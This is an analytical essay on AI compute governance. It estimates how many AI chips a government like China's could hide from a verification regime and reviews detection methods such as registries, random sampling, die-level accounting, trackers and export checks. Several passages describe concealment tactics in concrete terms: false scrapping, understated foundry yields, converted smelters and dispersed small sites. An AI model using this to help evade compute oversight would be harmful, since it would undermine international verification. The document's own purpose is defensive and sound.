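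At the same speed, about 290 H100s could break MIRI's ban in 100 days. They would fit in 37 servers, weigh about five tonnes and draw less than 400 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The 400 A100s that allegedly reached China in the Janford case, one of the smallest prosecutions, could do it in under eight months, and 500,000 H100e could do it in less than 90 minutes. The lower end of Plan A's interval, 200,000 H100e, is about 700 times the number needed to break the ban in 100 days.

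Breaking the ban is much easier than building a dangerous model, though. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model publicly available since January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed limit. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained at the same scale. They also want to restrict research into such algorithms.

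A hidden stock would also keep its relative value better under MIRI's halt than under Plan A, where declared computing power keeps growing. Inspectors must therefore find a larger share of the chips at the start of MIRI's agreement, when they know least.

### A sum of three parts

A simple sum gives a rough idea of what a government in China's position could hide at the end of 2026:

hidden stock = smuggled chips still working and left undeclared + legal imports withheld + domestic output left undeclared

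The quantities in each term come from published estimates, but the shares that a government could conceal are assumptions, because no source measures them.

The three cases use the lower end, median and upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips through 2025, minus 5 per cent for a year of chip failures. Companies probably hold most of these chips, so a government that wanted secrecy might be able to use only some of them. The low case assumes it could use a quarter, the middle case half, and the high case all of them.

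Sellers have records of legal imports, so to hide those chips a government would have to claim that they had failed or gone missing. The low and middle cases add about 80,000 H200s delivered in 2026 to ChinaTalk's estimate of earlier legal imports, and assume that the government could hide 2 per cent and 10 per cent of the total. It could account for about 10 per cent by falsely claiming that 5 per cent of the chips failed each year for two years. The high case adds the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong to the upper end of ChinaTalk's range, and assumes that the government hides 20 per cent of the total.

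For domestic chips, all three cases start with the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had made by the end of 2025. The middle and high cases add Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for 2026. The low case adds only 250,000, based on IFP's (2026) calculation that a million H200s would be about four times China's output for the year. The middle case assumes that a sixth of the chips are hidden, which is the share a foundry would hide by reporting a yield of 50 per cent when it was 60. The low case assumes that 5 per cent are hidden, and the high case assumes half.

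| H100e | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 290,000 × 95% × 25% = 69,000 | 660,000 × 95% × 50% = 314,000 | 1,600,000 × 95% × 100% = 1,520,000 |
| Legal imports | 475,000 × 2% = 10,000 | 540,000 × 10% = 54,000 | 1,170,000 × 20% = 234,000 |
| Domestic output | 1,150,000 × 5% = 58,000 | 1,780,000 × ⅙ = 297,000 | 1,780,000 × 50% = 890,000 |
| **Total** | **about 140,000** | **about 670,000** | **about 2.6 million** |

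If the world has 50 million H100e at that point, the totals are about 0.3, 1.3 and 5 per cent of the global stock. The high case is more an upper limit than a forecast, because it requires every factor to favour the government at once, including control of every smuggled chip in the country.

Smuggled chips contribute the most to the hidden stock in every case, but only narrowly in the low and middle ones. They also account for most of the gap between the low and high totals. This ranking depends on the assumption that a government could conceal a larger share of its smuggled chips than of its domestic output. If it could hide only a sixth of each in the middle case, smuggled chips would contribute about 105,000 H100e and domestic output almost three times as much.

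Domestic output would probably overtake smuggling within a few years. Huawei is projected to produce around 2 million H100e in 2027 and 2028. A sixth of that would add over 300,000 to the middle case, while the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 would gradually fail. With no further smuggling, the middle case would reach roughly 900,000 H100e by the start of 2029, a little under 0.5 per cent of Plan A's 200 million. That falls between the 500,000 in the cheating branch and the median of 1.5 million. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because slightly different shares would move the total by several hundred thousand.

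The sum leaves out unassembled dies and memory, as well as any chips smuggled in 2026, for which there is no estimate. On the other hand, TSMC has records of the dies in many of Huawei's older chips, so hiding a sixth of all domestic output might be harder than hiding a sixth of what SMIC makes.

Ordinary computers and phones would add almost nothing to the total, because no government could secretly use enough of them. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

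### From a warehouse to a running site

A stock of 500,000 H100s would fill 62,500 servers weighing about 8,000 tonnes in total. If each boxed server took up a cubic metre, stacks five metres high would cover about 12,500 square metres, less than two football pitches. The warehouse would look much like any other from above.

Running the same chips would take about 625 megawatts before cooling and electrical losses, which typically add another fifth or more. That brings the total to at least 750 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. With the more efficient B200s, the same 500,000 H100e would need about 470 megawatts. Huawei's chips would probably need more power than Nvidia's because SMIC makes them with an older process.

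Over a year, 750 megawatts comes to 6.6 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1 per cent of China's electricity consumption, so it would not stand out in national statistics. But it is a lot for one site, and the local grid operator would certainly notice, since it would have to build substations and high-voltage lines or connect the site directly to a power station.

Satellite images can show most of this equipment. Analysts can watch a large building being built and use the number and size of its chillers and cooling towers to estimate how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so thermal sensors may show whether a site is running. Putting the servers underground would hide the building, but the heat would still have to leave through air vents or water.

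Images don't show what is inside a building, though. A government could put servers in an old industrial site that already had the power lines, such as an aluminium smelter. A smelter that produces half a million tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts. Analysts would be more likely to spot the conversion if they had images from before it, because the added rows of chillers would be visible, and a smelter doesn't need them. They would also need a reason to look at that site among the thousands of factories in a country the size of China.

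A state could instead divide the stock among many small sites. Fifty sites with 10,000 H100e each would draw about 15 megawatts per site, an ordinary load for a factory or commercial data centre, so satellite images alone would be unlikely to single them out. Training across these sites would be harder because the chips must exchange data constantly. According to the same essay on chip regulation, the largest successful decentralised training run was about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, even though it used proper AI chips. A government with its own fibre-optic cables between sites could probably do much better, and distributed training is improving, so the handicap may shrink. A state could also run many copies of a finished model at separate sites without much loss, because the copies have little need to communicate.

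More people would have to know about a running site than about a warehouse. If 5 per cent of 500,000 chips failed each year, technicians would deal with nearly 70 dead chips a day, as well as far more frequent faults that need only a restart. The project would also need network engineers, power engineers and researchers, some of them from well-known companies. Colleagues and foreign intelligence services might notice if several hundred such people stopped publishing and changing jobs. A single defector could reveal the project's location as well as its existence.

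A state can avoid these risks by storing the chips until it needs them, but it can't use them for AI development in the meantime. The stock would be a reserve for a crisis, and the state would still need a powered building to run the chips. A state might also combine hidden computing with declared computing, so inspectors can't judge what a hidden stock could do from its size alone.

### Would the stock matter?

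The first argument against worrying much about a hidden stock is that it would provide far less computing power than the rest of the field has. In Plan A, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, 200 times the 500,000 H100e in the cheating branch. A comment posted on the project's behalf under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026) estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. This gap is smaller, probably because the comparison is with single companies rather than the whole field.

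The same comment estimates that a covert project would have about a 10 per cent chance of secretly developing AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040. Alexander reports that a holder of 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say the plan would provide roughly a decade of slower development, so the margin between the two periods is not large.

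How long the gap protects anyone depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If better methods multiply what a chip can achieve by r each year, a project with G times less computing power catches up with a fixed target after

years = ln(G) ÷ ln(r)

For a 30-fold gap, this gives about 5 years if algorithms double in efficiency each year, but 13 years if they improve by only 30 per cent a year. That is the time a covert project would need to match what a leading company could do just before the deal. The project could also make up part of the gap by training for longer, while detection or a shortage of spare parts could stop it. The calculation still shows why an estimate of more than a decade depends on slow algorithmic progress.

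Plan A would try to keep that progress slow, but it would also require companies to publish their research so that each side could trust the other. A covert project would then get new methods without doing the research itself. The plan would allow this but try to limit the benefit. Companies would improve their AI mainly by adding chips, which a covert project couldn't copy, and regulators would steer research towards advances that don't transfer easily, such as methods that only work at great scale.

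Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, has objected that this creates "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*, because governments could quickly redirect an enormous stock of declared chips to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. One alternative is to limit the chips more tightly and let algorithms advance. That reduces the risk, but it also makes hidden chips relatively more valuable, because their owner benefits from every new algorithm while its rivals can't pull ahead by adding hardware.

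A covert project might also steal unpublished models and methods. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, warned that China may want to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms or the tacit knowledge needed for training. Stolen weights would most threaten an agreement based on counting chips, because a government that had a finished model could skip the training run, the step that a shortage of chips holds back most, and use its hidden stock to run or adapt the model. Under Plan A, data centres would have such slow connections to the outside that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But those defences wouldn't help if spies had stolen the weights before the deal.

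The record of Chinese AI companies partly supports both views. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan describes how they have used algorithmic and engineering improvements to keep pace with American companies despite having far fewer chips. So a shortage of computing power needn't leave a capable team hopelessly behind. But those companies could recruit openly, rent chips abroad and learn from millions of users, while a covert project could do little of that.

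Another objection is that a single new algorithm could make the gap irrelevant. A reader of Plan A pointed out that 1.5 million H100e perform at least 1.5 million petaflops, and that by one estimate a human brain needs only one petaflop. If researchers discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hidden stock could run more than a million human-level minds. A defender of Plan A replied that sudden improvements that need far less computing power than the leaders have seem to be rare, and that people have long had the chance to build brain-like systems and haven't succeeded. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about a decade in which researchers would have highly capable AI systems to help them.

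Even a successful covert project would have to turn its AI into power over other countries. If that meant building robots, factories and weapons, other governments could detect the build-up much more easily than the chips and respond before it was complete. Cyberattacks and some weapons design need no such build-up, so a hidden stock could do damage in those areas long before it could give its owner a lasting advantage.

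The agreement may also fail before the covert project succeeds. The comment that estimated a 10 per cent chance of covert success also estimated about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. Both governments would then regain control of their declared chips, which under Plan A would outnumber the hidden ones by more than 60 to 1 even in the worst case, so a secret reserve would add little to either side's strength. It would add far more if an earlier agreement had required both countries to destroy their chips, because the government that had kept some could start training while its rival was still rebuilding its factories.

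## What chip accounting could catch in principle

Inspectors can't see a hidden stock directly, but they can work out how many chips a country should have and then check how many it can show them. For one country over one year, the sum is

unaccounted-for quantity = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified scrapping − chips found

Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 300,000, imports 400,000, exports 50,000 and proves that it scrapped 60,000. It should then have 1,590,000. If inspectors find 1,540,000, then 50,000 are unaccounted for. Inspectors would need a separate balance for each model, because a surplus of old chips can hide a shortage of new ones, as may have happened at Megaspeed.

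The sum can also balance while a country is cheating. If it had 1,100,000 chips at the start but declared 1,000,000, the other 100,000 are missing from both the opening stock and the chips found, so they leave no gap. The same happens if a government leaves chips out of both its production figures and its inventory. A hidden chip creates a gap only if somebody outside the government's control, such as a foreign foundry or exporter, has a record of it.

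For the whole world, imports and exports cancel, so the expected stock is every chip ever made minus those scrapped. A chip that left Malaysia under a false description would leave a shortfall against that total even if neither Malaysia nor China had recorded the shipment. The shortfall would show how many chips are missing, but not who has them.

### Records from the foundry onwards

Counting is easiest to start at the foundries because there are so few. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, found fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the processes used for efficient AI chips. Inspectors could monitor the key machines there with continuous video. More companies can cut wafers into dies and package them, so Shavit proposes that wafers and dies travel under verified custody, with the most recent holder responsible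 for any that disappear. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, a shared directory would record the chip's identity and who owns it. The entry would need updating whenever the chip is resold or damaged.

Inspectors can identify a chip from the silicon itself. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, explains that foundries commonly burn a number into each die while testing the wafer. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. A cheat could corrupt the number, but changing it to a chosen one would require exposing the die and rebuilding tiny circuits, which would be very hard to do to thousands of chips.

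The post infers from industry practice that TSMC has an archive of these numbers. It proposes that TSMC publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the archive. If anyone later altered or deleted an entry, the archive would no longer match the fingerprint. Outsiders would learn nothing about individual chips. The fingerprint would be most credible if published before any dispute, because a government might later pressure the company. Even then, it would not prove that the original archive was complete.

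A list of dies would also overcount working chips, because some dies fail during packaging. Packagers would have to record which dies and memory stacks went into each component and which they threw away.

A printed serial number is poor proof of identity. In the Super Micro case, the accused allegedly put serial-number labels on replicas. Even a number that inspectors read electronically could come from a cheap device that imitates the chip's reply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes basic serial numbers as too weak against a determined state and suggests securing the identity with a secret key inside the chip. The chip could then sign a new message from the inspector, which an imitation couldn't do unless someone had extracted the key.

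The registry also needs rules for moving and destroying chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the MIRI proposal with the low training limits, would give governments 120 days to locate and register their chip clusters and move them to declared sites. After that, they would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country, and could not destroy any without oversight. For an international transfer, the sender and receiver would coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the agreement's technical body. Mismatches like the one between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures would then be discovered within weeks.

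Other proposals rely more on comparing separate records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that auditors check the registry against foundry logs, customs and shipping papers, and large cloud companies' purchases. A government can falsify one of these records fairly easily, but it would struggle to make them all agree, especially if foreign companies hold some of them.

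States could start a registry before they agree on a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with unique identities and a registry for the most advanced chips, then adding custody records and random audits, and later security features in the hardware. CNAS (2023) argued that measures against smuggling to China could also keep chips from rogue states and dangerous non-state groups. Each year of delay adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to trace. If worldwide sales in 2026 come to about 30 million H100e, a registry that started in January 2026 would by now cover more than half of all AI computing power ever sold.

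### Sampling a declared stock

Reading the identity of every chip would take a long time, so inspectors would probably check a random sample. If a share q of the declared chips is absent and they check n chips, the probability of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

To reach a chosen probability P, they need

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − q)

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. When the missing share is small, the required sample size is about 3 divided by that share, expressed as a decimal.

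The number of chips inspectors need to check depends on the share missing rather than the size of the site, unless the sample covers a large part of the site. If 10 chips are missing out of 10,000, checking about 2,600 is enough. But a fixed number of missing chips is harder to detect in a larger stock. The 290 H100s that could break MIRI's training limit in 100 days would be 0.0145 per cent of a declared stock of 2 million, so inspectors would need to check about 20,700 chips. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this task alone would take about 21 inspectors, which is expensive but feasible.

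Sampling is harder when some chips are missing for innocent reasons. Suppose 1 per cent of chips are always away for repair or listed under the wrong site, and a government diverts another 0.1 per cent. Inspectors who check 3,000 chips would expect to find about 30 missing for innocent reasons and three that had been diverted. They would need to check more than 100,000 chips to distinguish a missing rate of 1.1 per cent from 1.0 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of overlooking a real diversion. Recording the identity of each missing chip and asking the owner to produce it takes much less work.

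Inspectors must also draw a single sample from all declared chips, across every site. If a government has 50 sites and takes every diverted chip from one of them, inspectors who visit ten sites at random have only a 20 per cent chance of visiting that one, however carefully they count. Once the government learns which chips inspectors have picked, it must not be able to move any before they arrive.

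Sampling can't find a chip that nobody declared, because it isn't on the list that inspectors sample from. Sampling works only when combined with outside records. If Nvidia's records show that it delivered 100,000 chips to a country, the government must declare 100,000 or explain the difference. If it declares them all but has moved 5,000 to a secret site, inspectors have a good chance of noticing that some are missing.

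### An error as large as the hidden stock

If the world has 20 million H100e and the accounts are accurate to within 2 per cent, they could be off by 400,000 H100e. That is not far below the 500,000 in Plan A's cheating branch or the roughly 670,000 in the middle case of the three-part sum for a country like China.

To see how much this limits detection, assume that the 2 per cent covers 95 per cent of the possible errors and that they follow a normal distribution, so one standard deviation is 1 per cent. Inspectors set an alarm that would go off by mistake 5 per cent of the time if nobody were hiding anything. The probability that it correctly goes off is then:

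| Hidden stock (H100e) | World total of 20 million | World total of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 (low case) | 17% | 9% |
| 400,000 | 64% | 20% |
| 670,000 (middle case) | 96% | 38% |
| 2.6 million (high case) | over 99% | over 99% |

The chance of detecting the middle case falls from near certainty to below 50% just because the world's stock of chips has grown. Inspectors could make the alarm more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms. Repeating the count wouldn't help much either, because a wrong entry for chips scrapped in 2024 would still be wrong next year.

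Foundries probably know their own output to well within 2 per cent. Most of the error would come from later events, such as a university throwing out broken servers or a small company going bankrupt without telling anyone where its chips went. If 2 per cent of owners never replied to the registry, the accounts would be 400,000 H100e short without any government cheating.

The blog post distinguishes between knowing how much computing power is missing and knowing which chips are missing and who last had them. A record of specific chips and holders would help inspectors far more than a more accurate total, because they could start with the largest buyers. At eight to a server, 400,000 missing H100s would fill 50,000 servers, and a few hundred companies might have bought most of them. The number of missing chips would fall as inspectors resolved each case, though they would be able to trace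 some chips only as far as a dissolved shell company.

Exemptions create another kind of error. Shavit would exempt the small fraction of chips that individuals buy. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, 18 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s would together hold almost enough chips to exceed the training limit in 100 days, although they would have to be networked or moved to one place.

A registry's coverage also depends on how it defines an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls for simplicity. A registry using that definition might leave out the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. Scher and Thiergart also warn that consumer graphics cards could become a problem if better methods let people pool them for training.

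### Lessons from counting plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar errors for decades. States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and where it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies these accounts through measurements, surveillance and checks of each facility's layout (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

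Some of that material is hard to measure exactly. In a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the plutonium is in liquids, powders and residues inside pipes. Inspectors call the difference between the amount on the books and the amount they measure "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. An operator could remove enough for a bomb every year and the difference would still be within the measurement uncertainty.

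Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in this respect, because they come in whole units, each with its own number. Inspectors who look for a particular chip either find it or don't, so they could in principle account exactly for the chips in a declared data centre. The nearest equivalents to plutonium stuck in a pipe are dies that fail in the foundry and components that fail in packaging.

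In other ways, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, but a stored chip gives off nothing, and from a distance AI chips look much like other computers. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so an accounting error that is tolerable in an agreement's first year might be too large by its fifth. However, plutonium stays usable far longer than any chip.

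The IAEA's record shows the risk of relying only on declared sites. Its earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to give inspectors much stronger powers. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest version of the system, although a failure to detect a perfectly hidden programme would remain unknown. Even that version relies on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look for secret sites.

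### Three designs for a chip count

Shavit proposes counting chips in order to check what people have trained on them. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the owner's records of its training runs. They would need a full directory of chips because an owner could otherwise train a prohibited model on unlisted chips, which would never be sampled.

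The sampling formula is nearly the same as before. A developer with 100,000 H100s could use 314 of them for a year to train a model using about 10^25 operations. If each of the 314 has a 95 per cent chance of having saved a fingerprint in the past month, about 0.3 per cent of the developer's chips contain evidence. Inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one that does.

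Shavit estimates that detecting a run of that size anywhere in the world would require examining about 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100e. That is still reasonable because it falls between the world totals for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. But MIRI's limit is a tenth as high, so enforcing it this way would take about ten times as many inspectors.

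The proposal works only while the inspected party consents, and only on chips with suitable security features. Shavit accepts that hundreds of thousands of older chips lacked these features and might be impossible to find. The system could not reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on those chips. Many more such chips exist now than in 2023.

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on simple physical counting. Countries would declare their data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the chips was there. Cameras and controls at the exits could show whether anyone removed chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart would prefer most chips to be in a few large sites, which companies could still own and use remotely.

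One proposal is to count chips instead of searching for secret data centres. According to a 2023 estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would mostly find ordinary servers, and some governments would refuse access to buildings that also handle military secrets.

Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up an ownership registry in less than a year. Their estimate assumes worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. They also expect a cheating state to be willing to spend billions of dollars. Governments might agree to the plan in a crisis, but it would be unwise to rely on this estimate in ordinary negotiations.

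*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden clusters as a separate problem from the misuse of declared ones. To find hidden clusters, inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. The paper also includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, the last of which can work without the inspected government's consent.

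Baker and colleagues point out that a government that cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of noticing misuse at declared sites but only a 30 per cent chance of finding hidden sites, the system's real detection rate is about 30 per cent. A government could also combine small violations, for example by passing off some chips as scrap and others as spare parts, so that no single gap looks serious. To leave a margin for this, they suggest setting the limit for each type of violation at half the overall limit.

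The design covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It could be useful under an agreement like Plan A, where the concern is a stock of hundreds of thousands of chips, but it isn't meant to find a cluster of 290 chips.

An unexplained gap would rarely prove cheating by itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate, and if necessary demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some clusters or partial penalties. The agreement has to specify what happens when a government can't explain where its chips are. Otherwise, the government could let an investigation drag on while it used the chips.

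### Where each hidden chip would leave a gap

Accounting works best for new foreign-made chips. If the foundry registers each chip and every later holder reports its transfer, a missing chip has a known last owner. Under this system, Company-1 would have had to account for every server it bought. If the 2,107 servers in its warehouse were all replicas, an electronic check of a single chip would have revealed a problem. A buyer could still send the chips abroad and disappear, but if inspectors visited regularly, it couldn't keep diverting chips for two years unnoticed.

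For foreign-made chips sold before counting began, the manufacturer's records are much better than the records of where the chips went next. Scher and Thiergart hope that new laws and the small number of producers would help to locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips. Baker and colleagues also think that inspectors could trace many of them. But a smuggled chip would still tend to leave a gap in the accounts of a transit country.

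Even so, a worldwide inventory would for the first time put a measured upper limit on past smuggling. If inspectors found all but 600,000 of the chips ever exported, no government could be hiding more than 600,000 of those exports. An amnesty could reduce the number of missing chips further by letting companies that had bought smuggled chips register them without punishment. Inspectors could then concentrate on the remainder. A government that wanted a secret stock would have to order its companies not to take part, and that order could leak.

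To cover parts stored separately, inspectors would also need balances for dies and memory. Suppose TSMC's records show 2.9 million Ascend dies, and inspectors find a million Ascend 910C chips, which contain 2 million dies. If Huawei can show the remains of another 500,000, then 400,000 dies are missing. If one chip in five failed during packaging, the missing dies would be enough for 160,000 more chips, or about 120,000 H100e. Huawei would also need 1.6 million memory stacks, and inspectors could use Samsung's records to check whether that many were unaccounted for. The memory balance would be less useful for chips that use Chinese memory.

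Inspectors can easily catch false scrapping if owners must keep their dead chips, but it is almost impossible to catch otherwise. Comparing a site's losses with a normal failure rate isn't enough, because failure rates can vary widely, as they did on the Titan supercomputer. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's chips fail each year and its government claims 10 per cent. Half of the chips reported dead would then be missing from the scrap, and inspectors who asked to see five at random would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

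Inspectors can't identify some dead chips electronically, so chips would need a permanent mark that is hard to copy. Inspectors would also have to decide how to treat chips lost in a fire or a shipwreck. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner loses many chips or destroys them beyond recognition. A stricter rule would keep every such chip listed as missing.

Chips made in a state's own foundries are the hardest to account for, because the same government controls both the chips and the production records. Inspectors would have to be inside the foundries, or have cameras there, from the day the agreement begins. They could then count wafers and see whether the foundries were making AI chips or phone processors.

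With that access, they could check the foundry's reported yield the same way they check scrapping. If a foundry made 2 million dies and hid 200,000 good ones by reporting a yield of 50 per cent instead of 60, its declared pile of a million rejects would be 20 per cent short. If the foundry has to keep all its rejects, checking 14 at random would find at least one missing with more than 95 per cent probability. If it puts the good dies back in the pile for the inspection, retesting the same sample would reveal them. A million rejects would take up roughly as much space as 500 boxes of wafers, so lack of space isn't a good reason to throw them away.

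These checks don't cover chips that the foundry made before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have to reconstruct SMIC's past output of dies from its own logs and its purchases of wafers and chemicals. A government that expected an agreement could have several years to alter those records. It could also build a secret foundry, though Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, thinks other countries could watch for one by tracking the specialised lithography machines it would need, at least while those are still imported.

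## Trackers, location checks and inspections in practice

No international body counts AI chips yet. The closest thing to a trial of chip accounting is American export enforcement, which relies mainly on hidden trackers, site visits and tips. Researchers have also tested location checks that use the chips themselves, and in late 2026 Nvidia began requiring such checks from some customers. Most of the other methods are still proposals.

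### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of Dell and Super Micro AI servers that they suspected would end up in China. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) says that some trackers were as big as a smartphone and others much smaller, and that most were in the packaging. The authorities used them only in shipments they were already investigating. Reuters couldn't find out how often the authorities had used trackers or when they started, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*.

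A tracker can show where a shipment goes, but only if agents already suspect the shipment enough to plant one. It also stays with the packaging if the chips are moved to another box. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers before sending them to China, so a tracker in the original packaging would probably have led agents to the firm's premises but no further. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors could open every crate on its own territory and remove any trackers, so they would mostly help to identify the foreign middlemen.

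### Too few inspectors, and no list to check

BIS carries out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. It had 25 export control officers abroad when it requested its 2027 budget and wants more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The request would raise the agency's funding from $235 million to $450 million, as Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) reports, and would pay for about 290 more special agents, who investigate violations.

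BIS now has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to an Atlantic investigation cited in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The overseas figure may be lower than 25 because some officers aren't special agents or some posts are vacant. Former officials told The Atlantic that three or four agents at a time had been guarding the commerce secretary. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026).

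At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, 25 officers working only on this could check 25,000 chips a year, but Malaysia alone imported about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. A random sample of 25,000 would be more than enough, since about 3,000 checks will usually find a gap of 0.1 per cent, but BIS has no list to draw it from. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's licence and export records show what a buyer has received over the years, not what a site holds today. One programme required approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but Katten notes that the November 2026 rule abolished the programme.

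Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits highly effective but too costly for routine use. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case led them to advise inspectors to check representatives' credentials against names submitted in advance, look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its secret key.

They also propose cheaper methods. Inspectors could direct staff around a data centre over live video, though AI-generated footage makes this easier to fake than a visit. Alternatively, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would add little work for data centres, which already replace faulty chips. At one American computing centre, engineers each year replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 GPUs.

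A few such requests could expose a large diversion. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported really were elsewhere, seven random requests would have had a 96 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. BIS would first need a registry of owners and serial numbers, which could be hard to extend to chips that foreign companies resell.

### New reports from suppliers and data centres

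The November 2026 BIS rule creates some of the missing records. According to Katten, when American-owned companies use their exemption in the five newly licensed countries, the exporter must report each transaction by the first business day of the following month. A supplier that relies on the exemption for recommendation systems must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing the customer will get and what checks the supplier made. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient in writing that it will need permission to later provide large amounts of computing to a restricted customer.

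These reports should help establish who first received a chip. The duties Katten lists don't include reporting serial numbers or confirming later that the chip is still there, so they would not have caught Company-1 after delivery.

Malaysia plans a law that would require data centres to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that the government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is, and that 55 of 117 approved projects are running. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some companies had rented space in Malaysia, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Malaysia has controlled exports of advanced American AI chips since 2025, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), so the new law would add information about what happens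 to the chips between import and export.

The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that it will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, and that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Some operators may not have them either, because they rent out space and power to companies that bring their own servers. An international registry would need to cover chips of every make, since a covert project could use any of them.

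Electricity use is a rough check on the declared number of chips. A site with 10,000 B200s, rated at 1,000 watts each, should draw about 10 megawatts for the chips alone at full load. If it draws only 2 megawatts month after month, most of the chips are idle, uninstalled or gone. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips don't always run at their rated power, and that cooling and other equipment vary between sites. Removing 500 chips might not noticeably change the electricity bill. Johari hasn't said whether Malaysia's planned law will require serial numbers or inspections, either of which would be much better evidence.

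### Paying informants

Tips can help investigators, as in the Houston smuggling case, where one led agents to the New Jersey warehouse. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps to collect. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting site and 60 days to open an investigation after receiving a credible report. The bill would also forbid employers to punish staff for lawful reports.

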